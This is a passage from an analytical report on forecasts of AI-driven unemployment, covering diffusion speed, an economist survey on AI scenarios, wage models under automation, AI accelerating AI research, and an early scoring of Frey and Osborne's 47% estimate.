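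An analogy, in Kokotajlo's terms, resembles a reference class but has to meet lower standards, because it can rest on a few loosely similar cases. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. Someone who estimates when they will finish this year's Christmas shopping from when they finished in each of the last ten years is using a real reference class. Power looms, telephone exchanges and office computers were very different from one another, so AI would have to differ from them even more to fall outside the class. But each of those machines did a fairly narrow range of tasks, and a machine that could do nearly all tasks would be different in the respect that matters most for jobs.

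## Which lessons from past forecasts apply to AI

A forecast such as Dario Amodei's, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, can be wrong about the date, the size of the disruption, or whether such a disruption is possible. Past failed forecasts give good reason to doubt the dates and sizes in AI disruption forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence that the disruption is impossible.

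### Slow diffusion

Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but productivity did not measurably rise for decades, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI. Part of the reason, according to Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), is that motors replaced older sources of power gradually, and firms had to redesign their factory layouts and production processes around them.

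The modern tractor appeared in America at the start of the twentieth century, and The Economist notes that the farm workforce then took generations to shrink. Personal computers went on mass sale in 1977, but the productivity boom that economists credit to information technology came in the late 1990s. The economist Paul Krugman says this boom faded disappointingly early.

The slow spread of new technology is mainly a reason to doubt a forecast's timing. Someone who predicted in 1910 that machines would take most American farm jobs would have seemed wrong in 1920 but been right by 1970.

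Gradual adoption can also make the disruption smaller. Esposito and Zhang built a model in which AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer paid hours, but firms need time to expand their sales. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6%. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of 1% and recover after about seven years, because firms expand and new products arrive while automation is still under way. They based the seven-year period on how AI has spread so far. Faster adoption would bring the fall in hours closer to 4.6%.

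### Technical feasibility and actual use

Forecasters have often judged how employers will use a machine by what it can do, as Jeremy Rifkin did in his forecast about 90 million jobs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a more recent example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Projections still show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan adds that this growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI.

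Even when workers use AI, the tasks it can't speed up limit the gain. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it.

The gap between what a technology can do and what firms use it for makes disruption later and smaller than the technology's capabilities alone would suggest. In 2024, for example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. As the Forecasting Research Institute summarises his argument, most tasks exposed to AI are low in value, not yet reliably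 automatable, or both.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different assumptions from Acemoglu's about adoption and which tasks are profitable to automate, and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If AI could profitably do half of the economy's tasks at a saving of 40%, Acemoglu's method of multiplying the share of tasks by the saving would give a productivity gain of 20% over the decade, or nearly 2% a year. His estimate is a good argument against expecting large effects from the AI of 2024, but it doesn't cover much more capable systems.

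### Offsetting forces and government action

Forecasters who leave out the compensation mechanisms often overlook new work, some of which is easy to miss because it appears in firms that don't exist yet. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms already operating before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people by 1998, while employment at firms that started in 1978 or later grew by 43 million. A forecaster looking for replacement jobs therefore needs to count new firms as well as established ones. These figures don't show that computers caused either change, because old firms shrink and close in any period.

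Offsetting forces reduce the net loss of jobs, but not the number of people who lose a job they already have. They reduce the net loss only while new firms need human workers.

Government action makes a slump shallower and shorter, and it can also help displaced workers directly. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a study of an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened their unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000.

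The institute asked economists about a similar retraining offer for people displaced by automation. They estimated that the offer would raise labour force participation by one percentage point by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, but they also expected participation to fall by more than three points in that scenario. They saw only a 10% chance that the government would introduce the policy by the end of 2026, so a forecaster can't assume that a government will act just because acting would help.

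### Gordon's growth ceiling

The Economist's argument that disruption will be slow relies on the economist Robert Gordon's finding that output per person in the leading economy has grown no faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. At that rate, it takes 28 years to double. Countries that were catching up have grown faster by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed.

In the middle of the twentieth century, America grew at a record rate for an economy at the technological frontier, without mass unemployment. According to The Economist, workers at times changed industry or occupation more than twice as fast as they do now, yet many people remember those years for rising wages.

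Gordon's ceiling describes past growth. To treat it as a law, we would need a reason why growth can't go faster. The speed at which firms and workers can change doesn't seem to be that reason. While China was catching up with richer countries, its output per person grew by roughly 8% a year for three decades and hundreds of millions of people moved to cities, which required much faster change than 2.5% growth does. A more plausible limit is how quickly people invent useful things, and AI might raise that limit.

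The ceiling on growth has also risen before. The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that the sustained growth of the steam age was unprecedented, and so was the acceleration that came with electrification. A ceiling calculated in 1750 would have been much lower, and later growth would have exceeded it.

Gordon's figure is still a good reason to want strong evidence before forecasting growth of 5% or 10% a year. It is also a reason to lower estimates of how big a boom would be and how fast any resulting job losses would happen. The Economist also suggests four signs of a break with the past: growth per person above 2.5%, a jump in profits, weak wage growth and large job losses in many industries.

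### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for applying these lessons in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so they don't think a laboratory breakthrough should count as evidence against their forecast.

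Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage faces delays. For example, hospital software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Institutions can take even longer to change. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost.

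In his slides, Narayanan puts the timescale for AI's transformative effects at "over decades". He and Kapoor say 2027 will be pretty much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, partly because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. This is reasonable, but it makes most of their view hard to score, since a quiet 2027 would also be compatible with rapid change in the 2030s.

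*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the best-known reply, written by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy complicated prediction software, but doctors began using ChatGPT without waiting for the hospital's approval. One study cited in the reply found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The reply also stresses that AI companies can use their own models immediately, with few of the obstacles a hospital faces. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

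### How fast AI is spreading

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at the same point after their launch. Anthropic (2025) attributes the speed partly to ease of use, since people can type to AI on devices they already own. Electricity needed new wiring and often a new factory. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* adds that new technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, so judging by electrification probably overestimates AI's lag.

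More recent figures show a large gap between trying AI and relying on it. The table uses data from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), Barclays research reported in Pound Sterling Live's *Companies Still Don't Know Where Their Potential AI Gains Lie*, and a Census Bureau survey of firms, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

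| Who uses AI in the United States | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Working-age people who have used it for work | 45% | Mid-2026 | Pound Sterling Live |
| People who use it for work every day | Just under 14% | Mid-2026 | Pound Sterling Live |
| Firms that use AI in at least one function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

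The firms that use AI are larger than average and employ 32% of workers, but 57% of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions. Daily use at work has grown slowly. Bick and his colleagues put it at 10% of employed people in late 2024, though the Barclays figure may cover a slightly different group. Use also varies widely by sector, from 18% in America's information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

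Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure AI use by hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected AI to assist 40% of working hours by 2050. If the gain per assisted hour stayed at 25%, productivity would rise by 10%, or about 0.4% a year over 25 years. Using 2024-level AI much more widely would therefore still leave growth far below Gordon's ceiling.

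Larger effects would require AI that adds more to each hour of use or works without a person. Surveys of how many people use AI and for how long won't capture most of what it does if it works alone. The critics are right that people have taken up AI unusually fast, but the data do not yet show firms reorganising around it as quickly.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The economists Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela led the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in March 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and his colleagues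 weighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

Participants first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI's abilities in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
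| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as quickly as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Does years of research in months or days | Assist in any home or factory | 14.0% |

They then made an overall forecast of the economy that accounted for their uncertainty about AI, and a separate forecast for each scenario, assuming it came true. The table gives each group's median for the overall forecast and for the rapid-progress scenario. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

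| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Same, rapid progress | Participation rate, 2050 | Same, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, although they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and his colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

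Karger and his colleagues say even the rapid-progress forecasts have historical parallels, such as growth after the Second World War and labour force participation before large numbers of women took paid jobs. These parallels are looser than they seem. American population growth is now below 1% a year, so total growth of 3.5% would mean more than 2.5% per person, which would exceed Gordon's ceiling. A participation rate of 55% would be lower than in any year since the monthly figures began in 1948. The rate was low in the 1950s largely because many married women worked unpaid at home while their husbands earned a wage, whereas in 2050 it would be low partly because AI had taken people's jobs.

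The medians also don't show the wide range of the forecasts. The economists' combined answers gave about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 if AI advanced rapidly. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of rapid progress followed by a fall in participation without precedent in the United States, even though the economists relied heavily on historical patterns.

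### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. Karger and his colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from different views about the economy within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from differences over which scenario would happen.

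Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, but this hardly affects their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so the difference between 6.7% and 20% changes the overall forecast by just 0.13 points. Growth forecasts for the moderate scenario alone varied more, with the middle half running from 2.2% to 3.0%.

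Two economists may also have imagined quite different AI systems under the label "rapid". Karger and his colleagues accept that some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI, though they doubt that much of it is.

### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

AI's abilities have developed too unevenly to match any one scenario. In mathematics, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad before the survey began, and AI has since solved open research problems.

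Imas describes software agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code taking over work that developers had been doing by hand only weeks before. But the moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all five-day freelance software jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person. Robots are furthest behind, since the rapid scenario requires them to be able to assist in any home or factory, and none can do that yet.

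Karger and his colleagues report that a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress was more likely than their own participants did, but made similar economic forecasts.

With four years left until 2030, the advances in mathematics and software are a good reason to put the chance of rapid progress above 14%, though the robots required for the full scenario may well not arrive in time. Under the economists' assumptions, raising that chance to 50% would increase expected growth in 2030 only from about 2.5% to 2.8%. Anyone who expects much higher growth has to explain why AI would spread faster, or have a larger effect once it has spread, than the economists assume.

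### No precedent is not a proof

The fact that machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment doesn't prove that they can't, although some people draw that lesson from the failed forecasts. In 1900, no country had ever grown plenty of food with about 1% of its workers on farms, but the United States does so now.

A past case is strong evidence against a prediction only if the conditions for the predicted event were present and the event still didn't happen. Two centuries of automation provide many such cases for machines that took over some tasks, but none for a machine that could do nearly all paid work for less money than people would accept, so there will be no direct evidence of how such a machine affects employment unless someone builds one.

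## Features of AI said to break the comparison with the past

People who expect AI to break with two centuries of precedent usually point to features of the technology itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists four. AI can enter every sector, it replaces mental as well as physical work, it can act without supervision, and it may be able to improve itself. Economists who model advanced AI add that companies can copy a trained system cheaply, and that AI could take over newly created work as well as existing work.

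Three questions help to test each claim. The first is whether people said the same of earlier machines. If they did, the claim may have been false then and true now, but whoever repeats it should show what has changed. The second is whether it is true of AI today, and by what measure. The third is whether the feature would disable one of the compensation mechanisms that have so far created work after displacement, since a feature can be real and new without disabling any of them.

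### Generality across tasks

Leontief and Rifkin both thought computers were entering every kind of work. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution quoted the US labour secretary's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Steam and electricity also powered almost every industry, but engineers had to build an electric motor into a different machine for each job, and most of those machines needed an operator. The claim about AI is stronger, because a single system is supposed to do many different people's jobs.

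A computer in 1964 could run a payroll but not write a school essay. Today's language models can write essays, program and prove theorems. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten mental abilities on which 100% would match a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Such models did well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at storing long-term memories.

Trammell and Korinek note in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) that progress in robotics has been slower. So for now, the claim that AI is general holds better for mental work than for physical work.

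AI's generality mainly threatens workers' ability to change jobs. If AI improves at most office work at once, a displaced clerk has fewer other jobs to move to, as Rifkin feared when computers spread. But people can still take physical jobs, and jobs in which AI does most but not all of the tasks.

### Speed of improvement

The 1964 committee said that the major difference between the automation revolution and earlier ones was speed. It argued that farming had taken centuries to spread and industry less than 200 years, while the effects of automation were visible across the industrial world almost at once. The committee also forecast that output per hour would grow faster, but its growth slowed.

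Today's claim rests on better measurements than earlier ones did. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, compared with every two years for the number of transistors on a chip. O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate to systems more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. "Capable" overstates what is being measured, which is how long a task would take a person. A system that can finish a ten-hour task isn't necessarily ten times as useful as one that can finish a one-hour task. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the trend may not carry over to real-world work.

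Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in an update from the evaluation organisation METR titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. So AI's abilities are improving unusually fast, even if nobody can say exactly how fast. But the 1964 committee measured speed by output per hour, which depends on what a technology can do and on how widely and how well firms use it.

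AI could displace workers faster than the compensation mechanisms create new work, even if those mechanisms still work. New firms need years to grow, and workers need years to retrain. If AI displaced people within five years and new work took fifteen to appear, the decade in between would be very bad.

### Labour that can be copied

A company that has trained an AI system can run a second copy for the price of the computing. Manufacturers could copy a power loom but not the person who minded it, so a growing industry had to hire and train more people. That training took weeks for a loom minder and takes more than a decade for a surgeon.

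How many copies the world could run is very uncertain. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. They calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) cites 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a brain and a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers, which would be enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains.

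Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of computing has doubled about every ten months. If that continued, it would be enough to match the world's 3.6 billion workers in about 2033 by their figures, and between about 2035 and 2041 by Restrepo's. These dates assume that AI uses computing as efficiently as the brain does, which no developer has achieved across all kinds of work, and that chip production grows rapidly for many more years.

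AI labour is also not always cheap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than most researchers earn. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and the AI may do the work of several assistants, but the labour is still far from free.

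If copies of an AI become cheap, lower prices will create fewer jobs, because a firm that wins more customers can run more copies instead of hiring, at least for tasks the AI can do.

### AI doing AI research

Engineers have used machine tools to make machine tools since the nineteenth century, and computers to design computers for decades. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good went further and claimed that machines could do the research themselves and set off an "intelligence explosion". The evidence on this claim from late 2026 is incomplete and comes mostly from the companies that build AI.

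OpenAI reported that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose these tasks, and people tend to hand over what they think an assistant can manage, so the agents' success rate across all research tasks is probably lower. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

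Progress may not speed up much when AI agents complete more tasks, since the tasks they still fail at may be the ones holding it up. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But his interview remark is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

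METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI is speeding up AI research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, but outsiders can't check by how much.

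Whether faster research would keep accelerating itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the whole economy that implies 10% more research eventually improves technology by about 3.3%. If the economy becomes 3.3% richer and spends the gain on more automated research, technology improves by another 1.1%, then by 0.4%, and the total levels off at 5%. Growth would explode only if each round were larger than the last, which means 10% more research would have to improve technology by more than 10%. The equivalent estimate from the same research is about 50% for computer chips, if chip designers borrowed nothing from other fields, and estimates for AI software in other studies are above 10%. Progress could therefore keep accelerating within computing while the effect fades in the wider economy. Researchers may also have to wait for experiments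 to finish or for new data from the real world, however many copies of the AI they can run.

Self-improvement threatens few jobs outside research directly. It matters for employment because it could make AI more general, cheaper and more capable sooner.

### AI taking the new work as well

Rifkin overlooked work that nobody had invented yet, but some forecasters now accept that such work will appear and expect AI to do it.

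Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that new jobs are new combinations of old mental steps. For example, prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI, became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. A machine with all of them could do any job that people can.

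The argument is sound, but only if machines have all the abilities that jobs require. If they had nine out of ten, people could still do new work that used the tenth, and firms would have a reason to create it. Trammell and Korinek themselves warn that measuring AI against a list of today's tasks may greatly underestimate how far it has to go, because the list leaves out more complex work that will come later.

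Nobody can test AI on jobs that don't exist yet. AI research is a reasonable substitute because much of it is recent work without a settled routine. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on AI research tasks in seven months but still failed at more than half of those lasting two to four hours. AI can therefore take over some new work soon after it appears, which earlier machines could rarely do, while people keep much of the rest.

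### Why wages could rise and then fall

One might expect wages to fall steadily as machines take over tasks, but in Korinek and Suh's model they rise first.

The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines take over those that need the least first. Tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Early automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and plentiful machinery makes each hour of that work more valuable. Later, too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines also do, and pay drops to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

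With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is:

Y = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

Here m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery, L is the amount of labour and A is the level of productivity. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output. In the table, machinery stays at its starting level of 4.6 units per unit of labour. Output and wages are scaled to 100 where machines can do 60% of tasks, close to where the simulations begin.

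| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 54 |
| 40% | 60 | 82 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 121 | 83 |
| 80% | 133 | 44 |
| 90% | 133 | 35 |

The formula applies up to 82%. Beyond that, people and machines are interchangeable and the figures stay constant. Wages fall by more than half while a fifth of tasks still need people, so pay can collapse before machines replace people in every task.

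In practice, firms would build more machines, which would make the remaining human work more valuable again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2% a year |
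| Full automation within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, speed alone causes a severe collapse, but it is temporary because investment catches up while people still have tasks of their own.

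Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in wages robust but not the later fall. Versions of the model with much higher wages after full automation fit the same economic data. The model is better evidence that wages could suddenly change direction than of how low they would go.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo works out what would determine wages once AI could do all work. He defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which any job can be done with enough computing power, whether or not doing so is worth the cost.

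Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI can do it equally well for $50 of computing. No client has a reason to pay a person more than $50, so the wage can't rise much above $5 an hour. If the computing cost falls to $5, the limit falls to 50 cents an hour, even if the worker is as skilled as before.

A wage of $5 an hour might buy more than it does now, because AI would also make other things cheaper. Someone earning $20 an hour has to work ten hours to pay $200 for another person's ten-hour job. If the wage falls to $5 and AI does that job for $50, paying for it still takes ten hours of work. But rent may not fall with the cost of computing. A rent of $1,500 a month takes 75 hours of work at $20 an hour and 300 hours at $5.

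Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. If total wages fell below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. If the zone also needed land, workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it, so their old wages would no longer be guaranteed. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even then, the result applies only to total wages, so people whose skills AI could copy cheaply could still lose badly.

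Comparative advantage explains why people might have work at all. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, illustrate this with a common comparison of people to ants. A vastly superior being might still trade with ants because its own time has other uses. Suppose an hour of computing can produce medical research worth $40 or do four hours of a receptionist's work. Each hour of reception then costs $10 in lost research, so a person can charge up to $10 for it, even if AI would do it better. If computing becomes so plentiful that another hour adds only $4 of research, the limit falls to $1. Comparative advantage ensures that a person is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

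Comparative advantage doesn't ensure that AI will leave whole occupations to people. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country usually keeps making both goods, and its costs set the price the tiny one can charge. Restrepo expects computing to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as energy and logistics. It may never take over hospitality or live performance, because much human work, as Fortune (2026) summarises his argument, "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". Those jobs would survive because their wages stayed below the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

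Restrepo finds that AI's effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay.

### Explosive growth

If machines could do all work, they could also build more machines. Today a country that keeps adding machinery eventually runs short of people to use it. Without that limit, if every ten machines built one more each year, beyond replacing those that wore out, their number would double about every seven years. If each generation were also better at building the next, growth would keep accelerating. Economists call growth explosive when it is around ten times faster than today's.

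The 1964 committee made an early version of this claim when it wrote of "almost unlimited productive capacity", but the machines of the time needed people to build, program and repair them.

Land and minerals could slow the process. In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed amount of land and a constant population:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − share of income going to machinery)

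Machinery now earns about 33% of income, so if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5%. If machines took over all work and land kept 5% of income, machinery's share would approach 95%, and the same 1% improvement would make output grow by 20% a year. The result depends heavily on land's share. If land kept 20%, output would grow by only 5% a year.

Wages could rise or fall with growth on that scale. If machines were even slightly imperfect substitutes for human workers and land did not limit growth, wages would rise rapidly. If machines were perfect substitutes and land were scarce, wages could stagnate or fall while output multiplied. Forecasts of explosive growth and collapsing wages therefore need to be scored separately.

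### Leontief's horses

Horses are the clearest case of machines replacing almost a whole class of worker. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Yet the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph were taking over some of their work. Someone who relied on those sixty years would have concluded that machines create jobs for horses, and would have been right until engines could do the rest of the horses' work.

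The comparison between workers and horses is less bleak when extended to the present. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses has never come close to zero. The United States had between 6 and 7 million horses in 2023, mostly for riding, racing and showing. Still, that is only about a quarter of the number in 1920. If American jobs fell by the same proportion from today's level, about 40 million would remain.

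Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, as Leontief's Iowa farm family did. This protects people in proportion to what they own, and the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Someone with no savings would depend on wages, gifts or the government.

Voters could also choose to tax the owners of computing, share out its income, or reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call the reserved jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But a government that slowed automation to maximise wages would eventually give up almost all the output the economy could have produced. Taxing that output and paying people an income would leave much more to share. The difficulty is political. Workers have often won concessions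 by threatening to stop work, but Restrepo observes that "we would not be missed" in such an economy, so the threat would be weak.

Finally, customers may prefer some work to be done by people. The economist Alex Imas argues that when machines make most things abundant, human involvement becomes scarce and therefore valuable. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples. In chess, computers have beaten the best players for decades, but fans still follow human champions. Restrepo is sceptical and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Imas's argument seems stronger than Restrepo's where the person is part of what the customer is buying, but weaker where the customer mainly wants a result.

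In a very rich economy, people could earn a living from human services even if those services were a small share of output. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same. Those wages might not be spread widely, though, just as millions of people play chess but only a few earn a living from it.

### Which features matter only in combination

Rapid improvement and AI's role in AI research mainly make change happen sooner. By themselves, they would repeat what happened to handloom weavers and telephone operators, only faster and more harshly, with new work arriving too late for many of the people displaced.

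Generality, cheap copying and the ability to take on new work could end the process that created those later jobs, but only in combination. A cheap machine that does one task, like the power loom, doesn't end it. A general machine that costs more to run than a person would leave most jobs to people. If the machine can do only mental work, physical jobs remain, though they might pay badly once everyone wanted them.

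| Compensation mechanism | Why it has worked | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Firms hire people to meet extra demand | AI that can do the extra work and is cheap to copy |
| New kinds of work | People can do it before machines can | AI that has all the abilities new work needs and is cheap to copy |
| Remaining parts of a job | Machines can't do some tasks | AI general enough to do every part, including physical ones |
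| Falling wages | People can undercut machines | Computing so cheap that the competing wage is too low to live on |

In late 2026, the three features that matter most are only partly present. AI is general across much mental work but less advanced in physical work, it can be expensive to run on difficult tasks, and it still fails at much of the newest work. Even an incomplete combination of these features can do great harm. In Korinek and Suh's figures, wages more than halve when machines can do 80% of tasks and investment has not caught up.

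## How forecasts of AI job losses have fared so far

Most forecasts of AI job losses cover periods that have not ended, but two famous ones are old enough to score at least partly. People remember both as predictions about jobs, although they were mainly about what machines would be able to do.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Working with machine-learning specialists, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable if existing computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. An algorithm then estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, using nine traits that make work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Occupations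 with a probability above 70% employed 47% of workers.

The 47% therefore measures the share of jobs exposed to automation. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out future wages, regulation and any work that automation might create. Osborne and Frey (2018) later insisted in *Automation and the future of work* that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had made no claim about pace. But they had written in the original paper that machines could take over the high-risk jobs "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They can fairly be read as forecasting what machines would be able to do by about 2033, a date that has not yet passed.

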